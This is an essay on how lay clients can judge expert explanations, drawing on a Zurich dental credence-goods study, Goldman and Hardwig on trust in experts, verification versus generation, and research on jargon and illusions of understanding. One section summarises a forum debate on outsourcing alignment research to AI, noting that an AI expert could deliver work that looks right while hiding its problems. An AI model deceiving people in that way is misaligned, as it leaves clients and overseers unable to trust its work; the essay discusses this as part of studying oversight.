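# How far a lay person can judge an expert's explanations, and what follows for the oversight of professional advice

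## The gap in training between client and professional

Professional advice is advice that someone with specialised training gives to someone without it. A doctor recommends an operation, a lawyer a settlement, a financial adviser a pension plan, and an AI system may now recommend any of these. The adviser usually explains the recommendation, and the client has to decide whether the explanation is sound or merely plausible. Philosophers treat this as a problem about knowledge and ask how a novice can tell which experts to believe. Economists study it in markets for credence goods, which are services whose buyers cannot tell, often even afterwards, whether they bought the one they needed.

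The client, or lay person, is anyone who needs advice in a field in which they have no professional training. The adviser is whoever gives and explains that advice. The training gap is the difference between them in knowledge and practised judgement on the question at hand. The same two people can therefore have a wide gap on one question and none on another.

### A shallow cavity

A dentist shows her patient an X-ray, points to a dark patch between two teeth and explains why he needs a filling.

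| Step | What the dentist says | Can the patient check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | This is a recent X-ray of your teeth. | Yes. He remembers sitting for it, and his name and the date are on the image. |
| 2 | There is a dark patch here, between these two. | Yes, once she points to it. |
| 3 | The patch is decay. | No. He understands the claim but cannot tell decay from a harmless shadow. |
| 4 | It is an interproximal lesion of the enamel. | No. He does not know what the words mean. |
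| 5 | If we leave it, it will get deeper. | Not today, and perhaps never. |
| 6 | So you need a filling now. | No. He cannot tell whether this follows from the rest. |

The patient can check two steps out of six, and they are the two that nobody would dispute.

For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one patient with one X-ray to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich. He had a small patch of decay between two teeth that had not spread beyond the enamel, the hard outer layer. Four dentists who helped with the study examined him and independently agreed that, under the Swiss treatment guidelines, he should not have the decay drilled but should keep brushing well and return for a check in a year. Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) still recommended at least one filling. Each of the fifty proposed between one and six fillings, and together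 they named 13 different teeth. The median price was 444 Swiss francs.

The first four steps in the table would have been true for this patient. He had decay, and it was in the enamel. The problem was the later inference that a shallow cavity needed drilling. A second X-ray, taken after the study, showed that the decay had not advanced.

The patient was not a perfect test case, because he also had two even smaller lesions and a shadow under an old filling. These may account for some of the spread in the recommendations, although the four reference dentists agreed that none of them needed treatment. "Unnecessary" here also means unnecessary in the judgement of other dentists, but neither the patient nor the researchers had a better measure.

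### Esoteric and exoteric statements

The usual terms for the two sorts of step come from *Experts* (Goldman 2001), a paper on how lay people can choose between experts who contradict each other. An esoteric statement belongs to the expert's field, and the novice cannot tell from his own knowledge whether it is true. An exoteric statement lies outside the field, and the novice may be able to check it, either at once or later. Steps 1 and 2 are exoteric and the rest are esoteric.

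Goldman further divides esoteric statements into two kinds. A novice cannot assess a semantically esoteric statement because he does not understand it, typically for lack of the technical vocabulary. He understands an epistemically esoteric statement but still cannot assess it. Step 4 is semantically esoteric as the dentist phrases it. If she says instead that there is a spot of decay between two teeth, in the outer layer, the patient understands her but is no better placed to say whether the spot is decay or how deep it goes. The reworded statement is therefore still esoteric, but epistemically rather than semantically.

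A client may later be able to check a statement that he now has to take on trust. In Goldman's example, someone in the year 2000 says that there will be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 can only guess whether this is right, but ordinary people in Santa Fe on that day can check by looking up. Whether a statement is esoteric or exoteric therefore depends on the position of the person judging it, including their position in time.

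Dental predictions are seldom as easy to check as an eclipse forecast. If the patient accepts the filling, nobody will observe what the tooth would have done without it. If he refuses, an X-ray next year may settle the matter, but he will need a dentist to read it. He could wait for toothache, which he can detect for himself, but that evidence would come late, and a year without pain would not prove that the decay had stopped. These difficulties make a filling a credence good, unlike an eclipse forecast.

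Professionals also take statements on trust. The researchers in Zurich regularly changed the date on the X-ray so that it would always look recent. The dentists had to rely on their client for the date, a fact that takes no dental training to judge.

### What an expert is

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them successfully to new questions. An expert must have more true beliefs than most people, but must also have a substantial number in absolute terms, since someone who merely avoids a few popular errors in a field where nearly everyone is wrong is not an expert. The skill matters as much as the beliefs because clients bring new questions, such as an X-ray that appears in none of the dentist's textbooks.

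Goldman calls someone a reputational expert if people widely believe that he is an expert, whether or not they are right. Grundmann observes in his survey article *Experts* that reputation is neither necessary for expertise, since a genius may go unrecognised, nor sufficient, since a charlatan may have a reputation without the competence. The things a patient can see in a waiting room, such as diplomas and other patients, are primarily evidence of reputation.

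Grundmann also thinks expertise should not be measured by counting true beliefs. He imagines Max, who cannot do advanced mathematics but has a friend, a world-famous mathematician, who immediately answers any question he has. Max can therefore give true answers to almost any mathematical question, but he is still not a mathematician. Grundmann instead defines an expert as someone who has more evidence about the field than most people, reasons better from that evidence, and is good enough at it in absolute terms. Goldman requires experts to have skill, but he allows that the skill may consist in consulting an outside apparatus or data bank. His requirement may therefore not exclude Max, since it is not obvious why a friend on the telephone would not count as one.

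A third definition, from Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), ties expertise to sustained and systematic inquiry, which makes an expert's views less likely to be mistaken but does not guarantee that they are true. Hardwig does not require true views because, if only people who held them were experts, even the experts would often be unable to say who the experts were.

A client can't inspect the dentist's true beliefs or her evidence, so the choice between these definitions makes little difference when the dentist gives advice. Goldman's definition is good enough for most purposes. But the case of Max shows that a client expects to pay for someone who can work out an answer about this tooth, not only pass one on.

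### What the client lacks

Goldman writes that when an expert argues for a conclusion, the novice usually lacks some or all of the premises, the ability to judge how well they support the conclusion, and knowledge of what would defeat the argument.

When a dentist tells a patient that a patch is decay, she may believe this because of its outline, its position and the many similar patches she has seen before. She has probably not mentioned most of these premises, and she might find them hard to put into words if he asked.

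Even if the patient somehow had every premise and accepted them all, he would still have to judge how strongly they support a filling. "There is decay in the enamel" supports "fill the tooth" strongly if such decay nearly always goes deeper, and weakly if it often stays where it is. The sentence is the same in both cases, so only someone who knows how enamel decay usually behaves can say how strongly it supports a filling.

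A defeater is a fact that removes the support for a conclusion, often without making any premise false. There were several in the Zurich case. Under the guidelines, dentists leave decay of this depth alone, and a filling can itself raise the risk of later decay. The shadow under the old filling had sharp borders, which marked it as something other than decay, so it would not have supported drilling. Defeaters can also be defeated. If a patient was very unlikely to return in a year, the advice to wait and look again would lose some of its force, and the case for a filling might recover.

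Missing defeaters are probably the worst of these shortages, because the client has no sign that anything is missing. He can ask about an unfamiliar word, but an explanation that omits a relevant guideline sounds just as complete to him as one that includes it. Goldman was mainly concerned with a novice who hears two rival experts, either of whom may bring up what the other leaves out. A patient who sees only one dentist lacks that check.

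### The surgeon and the tax lawyer

A client may be unable to judge professional advice even when she is intelligent and reads well and her adviser is honest. Suppose a surgeon asks a tax lawyer how she should own the building in which she runs her clinic. He advises her to put it into a company and explains why. She can check the figures he has for her rent and last year's tax bill, and she can understand every word of the section of the statute he shows her. But she cannot tell whether a court has since read the section more narrowly, or whether another rule removes the benefit it provides. The lawyer would have the same difficulty judging a surgeon's advice about an operation.

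Like the surgeon, the patient in Zurich was not helpless. The researchers chose him after assessing the candidates' cognitive skills and reliability. He told some practices that he was a student of translation and others that he was a translator at a bank. Still, he knew that he needed no filling only because four dentists had already looked at his teeth.

The gap also exists within a profession. Hardwig concludes that an expert is often a layman within his own field. He describes a 1983 particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was obtained. All were experimentalists, and none could have made the revisions to theory that their results might call for.

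Dishonesty is a separate problem from the gap in training, though the two often occur together. Gottschalk and colleagues found that dentists who could offer an early appointment recommended unnecessary fillings more often. The likelihood of such a recommendation fell by more than one percentage point with each additional day of waiting time. This looks like self-interest, but it is an association across 180 visits and does not show whether any particular dentist was greedy, careless or sincerely convinced. The patient cannot tell either, since all three dentists could give him the same explanation in the same words. A penalty for lying might stop the greedy dentist, but not an honest one who had misread the X-ray.

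### From Plato to Goldman

In Plato's early dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person without medical knowledge could tell a real doctor from a pretender (170d–e). He is arguing with Critias, who has defined temperance as a "science of science", a knowledge whose only subject is knowledge itself. Socrates grants for the sake of argument that such knowledge could exist. Someone who had it could recognise that a man knew something, but not what he knew. To test a doctor, that person would have to judge whether the doctor spoke truly and acted rightly in cases of health and disease, which requires knowledge of medicine. Socrates concludes that only a fellow craftsman can tell the difference, and Critias apparently agrees (171c).

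The conclusion is a step in the refutation of Critias, so it would be rash to read it as Plato's settled view of doctors. It also applies to only one kind of test, an examination in the doctor's own subject. Socrates does not ask whether a neighbour with no medical training might learn something by counting how many of the doctor's patients die.

Hardwig revived the question for a society in which nobody can gather the evidence for more than a fraction of their beliefs. He argued that a lay person can rationally rely on an expert whose reasons they cannot judge. Goldman answered that such reliance need not be blind, and listed the kinds of evidence a novice might collect about an expert.

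### The objects of oversight

These discussions are about what one lay person can work out when facing an expert, but people other than the patient could also catch an unnecessary filling. Oversight is any arrangement that detects, corrects or deters bad advice, whoever operates it. It includes a second dentist's opinion, a licensing board and, in its way, a research team that uses a trained test patient.

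An overseer can judge a single piece of advice, such as a dentist's recommendation on whether to fill a tooth. The overseer needs the X-ray and the training to read it, but does not need to know anything about the dentist.

The question can also be about an adviser, such as whether a dentist recommends too many fillings. One X-ray is not enough to answer that, because a good dentist will sometimes make a bad call and a bad one will often be right. Gottschalk and colleagues treat each dentist's single recommendation as a simple measure of that dentist's quality, though one visit is weak evidence about a dentist. The 180 visits together are much better evidence about the canton's dentists as a group.

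Finally, the object can be a whole practice, a way of working that many advisers share, such as filling shallow cavities on sight. To judge a practice, someone has to compare the outcomes of people who receive the treatment with those of similar people who do not. Other members of the profession may be poor judges of a practice, despite their training, because they follow it too. Grundmann gives the example of the phrenologist Franz Gall, who was never an expert, since nobody can competently assess a personality from the shape of a skull. A conscientious board of phrenologists could have reviewed each of his readings and his whole career by the best standards of phrenology and found nothing wrong.

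## Judging an explanation on its merits

A client can judge advice in two ways. In direct assessment he asks whether the reasons given are true and support the advice. In indirect assessment he asks about the adviser: her record, her credentials, her interests or the way she argues. People who say that an explanation convinced them usually mean that they assessed it directly. A short argument suggests that, with a professional, they seldom can:

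1. To accept advice on its merits, a client must judge whether the reasons for it are true and how strongly they support it.
2. In a specialised field most of those reasons are esoteric, and so is the support.
3. A client who accepts the advice therefore relies on trust in the adviser.

Judging an explanation on its merits means, almost by definition, judging both the reasons and how well they support the conclusion. Goldman defines "direct" justification in much the same way. A hearer has it only if he is justified in believing the premises and in believing that they strongly support the conclusion. A patient who believes everything his dentist says about his enamel, but cannot judge how well it supports her conclusion, is still taking her word for how good her reasons are.

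The argument does not depend on the claim that most of the reasons are esoteric. If the advice depends on every step of an explanation, a client who cannot test one step still has to trust someone. The proportion of esoteric steps does affect how many mistakes he could find on his own.

### Hardwig and Goldman on trust

Hardwig describes a client who lacks good reasons of his own to believe something, but has good reasons to believe that an expert has them. The client has not done the research and may lack the talent ever to do it. He cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig thinks he could himself understand a study of how the mass media affect voters, but could not assess it, because he does not know the methods of social science. He cannot read the books that support relativity at all, because he lost a "desperate" struggle with first-year calculus.

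Hardwig still thinks B's belief is rational. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more, since each could check a smaller share of what was known. That would be strange, so he has a good argument against the view that trust in experts is always irrational, but it doesn't show that a particular patient is rational to trust a particular dentist.

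Hardwig gives the client very little say. The patient can raise an objection, and it may even be devastating, but only someone with the dentist's training can tell whether it is. If the dentist and her colleagues dismiss it, he may have to accept that it was a bad objection even though it still seems good to him. Hardwig makes an exception for objections to the adviser herself, for example that she is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for a colleague. He makes no exception for private study, and holds that a patient should not read up on his problem and then make his own diagnosis.

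Hardwig also holds that B's reasons are not evidence for the conclusion. On his view, when the patient learns that the dentist has evidence of decay, the case for decay is no stronger than before. This is an odd use of the word "evidence", since we normally count the opinion of someone reliable as evidence. Hardwig admits in a footnote that the point is disputable, and says that most of his argument needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's.

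He first called this kind of trust "blind" in a later paper, from 1991. Goldman objects to the word because it seems to imply that a lay person cannot be rationally justified in trusting an expert. A lay person may lack the expert's reasons, which Goldman calls R, but may have other reasons, R*, for thinking that the expert has good ones. Suppose you are near a road with your eyes closed while someone describes the make and colour of each passing car. You would probably believe him. If you then open your eyes and see that he is blindfolded and facing away from the road, you have good reason to stop believing him, even though you have learned only about the speaker. In a debate between experts, R* might include the fact that one of them answers every objection and the other answers none.

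Hardwig and Goldman are closer than Goldman's reply suggests. In Hardwig's original formula, B already has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, and B's reasons are what Goldman calls R*. The two philosophers differ over how easily a client can get such reasons. Hardwig thinks that a client who asks the right questions may expose only a few of the more obvious quacks, and that he would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion about his own doctor. Goldman claims only that a client can possibly have such reasons, and says that getting them may not be easy.

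Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, points out that Hardwig's formula can work without trust. Suppose the patient knows that the dentist knows that the patch is decay. Nobody can know something false, so the patch must be decay, and a patient who draws that inference knows it too. Trust comes in when he does not know that she knows. He lacks sufficient evidence that she read the X-ray properly, but has no sign that she misread it. Kappel thinks Hardwig had this case in mind. He argues that trust can still give the patient knowledge here, provided the patient is selective about whom he trusts and would stop trusting her if he noticed a warning sign.

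The patient in Zurich had some R* for every dentist he visited. Each had a practice and the usual equipment, and each could read an X-ray better than he could. These were good reasons to ask a dentist rather than a neighbour. But they applied about equally to the fifty dentists who recommended a filling and the 130 who did not, so he could not use them to judge whether a particular dentist's explanation was sound.

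### Errors a client can catch

Even if most of an explanation is esoteric, some of it is not, and a client can find some kinds of error without training in the field.

| Error | How it might appear at the dentist's |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | She says that the decay is only in the outer layer, and later that it has gone through it. |
| Circularity | She says that the decay will spread because it is the spreading kind, and that she knows it is the spreading kind because it will spread. |
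| Wrong arithmetic | She quotes 150 francs each for three fillings and writes 540 francs at the bottom. |
| False facts about the client's life | She says that he has not had a check-up for five years, but he had one last spring. |
| The wrong aim | She recommends the filling that will look best, but he wants the cheapest one that will last. |

In the last two rows the patient knows more than the dentist, who has to take his word for his history and for what he wants. An adviser who ignores what a client says about his own life and aims is making a mistake in the one area where the client is the better judge.

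A client can use these checks more easily to reject an explanation than to accept one. If the advice depends on every step, one bad step is enough to reject the explanation, and the client may be able to spot it. To accept the explanation on its merits, he would have to know that every step was good. Even a successful objection may not settle what he should do, since a dentist who is wrong about a patient's last check-up may still be right about his tooth.

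The mistake in Zurich would have passed all five checks. Suppose a dentist told this patient that he had a spot of decay in the enamel, that it could get deeper and need a bigger filling, and that he should therefore have a small one now. She has not contradicted herself or argued in a circle. The price can be correct, she has said nothing false about his life, and he shares her aim of keeping the tooth. The filling is still unnecessary. She has left out how often such decay stops by itself, and nothing she said would lead him to ask about it.

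The checks also depend on knowledge of the field more than they first appear to. If the dentist calls the outer layer "enamel" the first time and says "the lesion extends into dentine" the second, the patient will miss the contradiction in the table unless he knows that dentine is the layer underneath. He may also think a dentist is contradicting herself when she says that a tooth is decayed and that it will not hurt, although early decay is usually painless. Hardwig is right that in such cases it takes someone with training to say whether the patient's objection is any good.

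Similarly, a client can be certain of a fact about his own life without knowing whether it matters. Suppose the patient corrects the date of his last check-up. The date matters a great deal if last spring's X-ray showed the same spot at the same size, because the decay may have stopped, but it may hardly matter if nobody took an X-ray.

### Checking and producing

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, calls it "extremely unpromising" for novices to settle a dispute between experts by assessing the issue themselves, because they would need much of the experts' training. But he adds in a footnote that choosing between competing answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out. If so, the patient may only need to be able to check a diagnosis, not make one.

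For some tasks, checking an answer is easier than finding it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but is trivial to check. In an ordinary nine-by-nine puzzle, the checker makes sure that the solver has not changed the printed digits and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9. A child can do this without knowing how the solver found the answer. The child also knows when the check is complete, because no fact outside the grid could make a correct solution wrong.

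A diagnosis has no such list of checks, since the patient cannot observe today what would happen to the tooth without a filling. A contract clause is hard to check for another reason. Suppose the tax lawyer's client, the surgeon, is buying her building, and her lawyer writes a clause to protect her if the seller has hidden a defect. She can see that the clause mentions hidden defects, but it has to hold up in any dispute, including ones nobody has thought of, and a court may read it together with another clause that takes the protection away.

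Even a single product may be easy to check in one respect and hard in another. Wei's other example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, although people can quickly tell whether it works. They can see whether the pictures load, but not whether the company stores their passwords safely.

John Wentworth, an AI researcher, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that people generalize from a biased sample when they claim that checking a solution is easier than producing one. Many of them have in mind NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. In his view, these examples support the claim only for problems whose solutions are easy to check.

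He gives an example where the order is reversed. Anyone who can program can write a program that stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends. But no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Readers replied that someone buying a program doesn't need such a procedure, because he can refuse a program unless he can see that it will stop, and ask for a simpler one. They added that the simplest programs that stop are also easy to recognise.

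Another reader's example shows how a producer can make the checker's job easier. Multiplying the primes 101 and 103 to get 10,403 is easy, but someone who sees only 10,403 has to search for its factors to confirm that it is the product of two primes. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the search can become hopeless. If the producer also supplies the factors, the checker only has to multiply them and test that each is prime. An explanation can help a client in the same way, but only if he can check it. When a dentist explains her reasons, she usually gives the patient more statements that he cannot test.

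Checking work is therefore easier than producing it only when the client knows what would count as success and can test for it, or follow the evidence for it, with less skill than the work itself required. A sudoku meets this condition, but the diagnosis and the clause do not.

Someone who cannot follow a line of a mathematical proof can still find out whether it is valid by running a program, provided the theorem and proof are written in a formal language. The program, called a proof assistant, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Human readers are less dependable. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map was generally accepted for eleven years before someone found the mistake.

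The proof checker checks the proof of the formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement matches what the client meant. Suppose a client wants proof that a program sorts any list of names into alphabetical order, and the formal statement requires only that the names in the output be in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name and returns an empty list would satisfy this statement, and the proof would be valid. Anyone who reads the formal language may notice that the statement should also require the output to contain the original names, but a client who can't read it has to trust someone who can. For larger programs, writing down exactly what the program should do can take about as much work as writing the program.

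### Buying work that one cannot do

In 2022 and 2023, Wentworth and Paul Christiano argued on LessWrong, an online forum, about whether these limits matter in practice. Both work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and they wanted to know whether people could hand that research to an AI system. They mostly discussed the more general question of buying expert work that the buyer cannot do.

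Christiano thought that a lay person can often judge an explanation on its merits. In the exchange below Wentworth's post, he argued from everyday experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and that he can tell whether software is useful to him more easily than he could write it. Wentworth replied that people tend to outsource work that is easy to check, so their experience of outsourcing is a poor guide to work that is hard to check. He added that reviewing is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. If missing one carried the death penalty, he expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write a paper either if the penalty for making an error were death. He thought delegation could work as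 long as cheats had a meaningful chance of being caught.

That reply is fair where somebody checks the work often enough to punish cheats. It helps the patient less, because he sees one dentist about one tooth. If he has no chance of detecting an unnecessary filling himself, he depends on somebody else to catch it.

Christiano's better argument was that faults are often easier to confirm than to find. It is very hard to establish that a large program has no security hole, because the defender has to search all of it for something an attacker could have hidden anywhere. But once someone points to a hole, others can usually confirm it. He had looked at entries to a contest for programs that look innocent but do something malicious, and he thought lay people could recognise the trick quickly once someone showed it to them. So a client might use one AI system to find the faults in another's work.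 Christiano asked for examples of faults that were hard to recognise even after someone had pointed them out.

Wentworth thought that the lack of examples proved little, because such an example would be hard to recognise. He suggested juries as indirect evidence, since they are unreliable and so presumably a lawyer can sometimes point out a real flaw that the jurors fail to see. Another reader objected that juries may go wrong for other reasons, such as misunderstanding the legal test or ignoring it. Christiano answered that one could look at fields where the truth comes out in the end. For example, a person who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in, even if nobody follows her reasoning.

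In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth argues at greater length that the client's ignorance is the main obstacle to buying intellectual work. The expert may deceive the client by delivering something that looks right and hides its problems. The work can also fail without any deceit. The client and the expert may each wrongly think they have understood the other, or a well-meaning expert may give up on the client's confused instructions, do what seems best and guess the client's preferences wrongly.

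People buy intellectual work successfully all the time, and most office jobs consist of it. But the buyer can often do the work too, like a manager who used to write software and now reviews a junior colleague's code, whereas a patient cannot do a dentist's work. Christiano seems to be right about faults that someone can demonstrate, and software has many of these. A second dentist who thinks the decay is too shallow to drill can give the patient the guideline to read. But she cannot show him how deep the decay goes in a way that he can check, so he still has to decide which dentist to believe. Wentworth's point is also hard to avoid when the client wants to know that nothing is wrong, because confirming some faults does not show that there are no others.

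### Skilled outsiders on specialist questions

*GPQA* (2023), by David Rein and colleagues, gives one measure of how far intelligence, time and a search engine can make up for missing training. Specialists wrote several hundred difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists, who had or were working towards a doctorate in the same field, answered 65% correctly, or 74% discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, even though they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would have scored about 25%, since each question had four options.

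These outsiders had the right answer on the page and had to recognise it, which is closer to checking an answer than producing one. They did only a little better than chance, even though most of them would have been better than the average patient at finding and reading technical material.

Ordinary advice is probably easier to judge than this result suggests. Rein and colleagues wanted questions that outsiders could not answer by searching the web, and many of a patient's questions are easier than that. The specialists also got some questions wrong, so the outsiders' lack of expertise does not account for all of the difficulty. The outsiders saw four answers without explanations, whereas a client normally gets one answer with an explanation. A good explanation might have helped them recognise the right option, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong one could have lowered their score.

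## The feeling of having understood

A patient who agrees to a filling because the explanation made sense is relying partly on his own feeling of having understood it. He can get that feeling from an explanation that he has not understood or that is false.

Suppose a dentist makes each of these remarks to the patient in Zurich, whose shallow decay did not need drilling:

| Remark | Satisfying? | Understood? | Correct? |
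|---|---|---|---|
| "It needs a filling because the interproximal lesion has destabilised the enamel matrix." | Yes | No | No |
| "You have this cavity because you ate a toffee last night." | No | Yes | No |
| "The lesion is non-cavitated and confined to the enamel, so we monitor it." | No | No | Yes |

The remark about the enamel matrix gives a cause in technical language. The listener may feel that this settles the matter, though he could not say what it means. He understands the remark about the toffee but rightly doubts that one sweet could do so much in a night. The advice to monitor the lesion is correct under the Swiss guidelines, but he hears only unfamiliar words and a dentist who proposes to do nothing.

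Explanatory satisfaction is how good an explanation feels to the person who hears it, and psychologists usually measure it by asking for a rating. To understand an explanation, a person has to grasp what its steps mean and how they are supposed to lead to the conclusion. A person can understand a false explanation in this sense, as a historian of astronomy understands Ptolemy's account of how the sun moves round the earth. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper, separates understanding from the sense of understanding and argues that people often have one without the other. A client can test his own understanding to some extent, for example by trying to explain the matter to somebody else, but this doesn't test whether the explanation is correct, because he may repeat a false one perfectly.

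### Jargon in empty explanations

Technical language can make a weak explanation more attractive. Much of the research on this effect goes back to *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), by Weisberg and colleagues. In 2015 Fernandez-Duque and colleagues reported that superfluous neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more appealing, and in 2024 Bennett and McLaughlin reviewed the research and concluded that neuroscience explanations "really do satisfy". Researchers have found similar effects with mathematics and other sciences, and the extra length of the explanations does not fully account for them. But other studies found that readers rate explanations with jargon as harder to understand.

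Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, tried to reconcile these findings in nine experiments with 6,698 participants. The two groups of studies differed in how good the explanations were, whether participants were asked about satisfaction or comprehensibility, and whether the jargon was added to the plain words or replaced them, so Cruz and Lombrozo varied all three.

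One topic was why some candy gives off light when it is crushed. A circular explanation merely restated that candy can give off visible light because it is crushed. In a version with jargon, charged leptons collide and release visible light "in the form of electromagnetic waves". (Leptons are a family of particles that includes the electron, and visible light always consists of electromagnetic waves.) A complete explanation described the steps in between: crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy, and this energy can be absorbed and re-emitted as visible light.

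There were also minimal explanations, which gave part of a mechanism. The minimal explanation of how scented candles cause bladder cancer referred to a series of unspecified physical, chemical and biological changes that lead to uncontrolled cell replication.

Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7. The table shows estimated satisfaction without jargon and how it changed when the researchers added jargon or replaced plain words with it.

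| Explanation | Without jargon | Jargon added | Jargon in place of plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 |

Jargon raised satisfaction only when the explanation was circular. It made explanations harder to understand in every case but one, where adding it to a circular explanation had no clear effect. So people could find an explanation more satisfying while admitting that it was no easier to follow, or even harder. Still, a circular explanation with jargon scored well below a complete one without it.

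In Study 2A, Cruz and Lombrozo compared circular and complete explanations in one experiment with 1,014 people. Adding jargon raised satisfaction with the circular explanations by 0.80 of a point but made practically no difference to satisfaction with the complete ones (−0.04). Participants also rated how far each explanation had gaps, meaning missing information that a complete explanation would need. They noticed the gaps in circular explanations when these had no jargon, but saw fewer when jargon was added. In an analysis of the ratings, this accounted for a little over half of the rise in satisfaction.

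The researchers concluded that people assume the jargon fills the gap in the explanation. Someone who reads that candles change "base excision repair" in bladder cells, and that this leads to cancer, assumes that base excision repair is the missing link, even without knowing what it is. The analysis is not conclusive by itself, since participants gave both ratings on the same page and either could have influenced the other. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but it did so for circular and complete explanations alike, so this effect doesn't easily explain why satisfaction rose only for the circular ones.

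Participants may also have learned something from the technical terms. A reader who knows what a lepton is, for example, would learn a little about the candy. The researchers therefore replaced the real terms with invented ones that conveyed nothing, some of which they made by rearranging letters, so that "hydrolysis" became "dryholysis". Adding these terms still made circular explanations more satisfying, and did so again when the researchers presented the explanations as social media posts. The increase was about half as large as with real terms, or less, so real jargon may convey something, although this comparison is between different groups of people.

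A lay person can reasonably treat an unknown word as a placeholder for knowledge that somebody else has. Most technical terms have a meaning, and a patient who hears "interproximal lesion" is right to think that dentists know what it is. His mistake is to assume that the term gives the reason for a filling, when it means only that there is decay between two teeth.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

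People overestimate how well they understand things even when nobody has used jargon. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned what shallow, partial and deep understanding look like on a seven-point scale, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

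Participants rated their understanding of the items higher before they tried to explain them than afterwards. They also overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. A person asked for a capital city either gives a name or does not, but someone who pictures a zipper can easily mistake the picture for an explanation of how it works.

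Another reason may be that people confuse what a thing does with how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works and probably wants instructions for connecting a phone, not an account of radio waves. A dental patient knows that a filling closes a hole. He may mistake this for knowing why his own decay would turn into a hole, which is the part of the explanation that matters in Zurich.

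The presence of an expert can make the illusion worse. According to *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion*, Sloman and Rabb (2016) found that people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher when they had read that experts fully understood it, even though the experts' knowledge did not help them explain anything. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that believing a source is authoritative could also deepen the illusion, and that the source may be an AI system. If so, a patient may feel that he understands his X-ray partly because the dentist next to him does, and a user may get a similar feeling from an AI system's long, fluent answer.

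### Answering a follow-up question

Cruz and Lombrozo borrowed two remedies from this research. In Study 3A, participants read and rated an explanation, then had to answer a question about it, such as how dangerous chemicals induce changes in cell replication. Only the complete explanations contained the answer. Participants had to spend at least thirty seconds on the question before rating the original explanation again. In Study 3B, other participants wrote their own explanation of the phenomenon instead of answering a question.

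Both tasks made participants less satisfied with circular explanations that contained jargon, and participants saw more gaps in them. But neither task removed the effect of jargon. On the reported estimates, the advantage jargon gave circular explanations fell from about 0.95 of a point to 0.55 after the follow-up question, and from about 1.1 points to 0.5 after participants wrote an explanation.

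Participants in Study 3B also predicted how good another person would think their explanation was. Those predictions were higher after an explanation with jargon, and they fell once people had written something. Although jargon had made people feel better equipped, only 22% of the explanations written after reading it contained any, in a sample of 374 participants whose answers the researchers judged usable.

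In Study 4, another 421 people rated these written explanations. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the writers had on the whole underestimated how good others would find their work. Unlike the others, writers who had read jargon but not reproduced it made predictions that bore no detectable relation to the later ratings until they had tried to write, and even then the correlation was only 0.16. The raters were lay people too, and they preferred the explanations that had kept the jargon. The study therefore shows that writing an explanation helps people predict what other lay people will think of it, not that it helps them know whether the explanation is right.

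A patient can use the same remedies at the dentist's. If the dentist says that a tooth needs a filling because the lesion requires restoration, she has only repeated her advice, since "restoration" means a filling. If the patient asks himself how decay in the outer layer makes a filling necessary, or if she asks him to repeat the advice in his own words, he will probably notice that he can't explain why he needs one.

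### A false explanation with no visible gap

None of the nine experiments tested a false but complete explanation. A follow-up question works by making people go back and look for a missing step. If an explanation has all its steps but one is wrong, people will find an answer to the question, and that answer may be false.

A patient who is wrongly advised to have a small filling now to avoid a bigger one later may not discover the mistake by asking how decay gets deeper. The dentist can tell him that acid softens the outer layer, the softened layer breaks down and bacteria get in. The patient can repeat all of this to a friend without a pause, and doing so may make him surer of advice that is still wrong for his tooth.

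For *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (2022), Kulgemeyer and Wittwer made two videos about the concept of force, each a little over two minutes long, with the same speaker, visuals and structure. One correctly explained that a force makes an object accelerate, and that an object can keep moving at a constant speed when no force acts on it. The other taught that a moving object stores force and comes to rest when the force runs out, which is false but fits what people see when a ball rolls to a stop. The researchers randomly assigned 149 students, most with little background in physics, to one of the videos.

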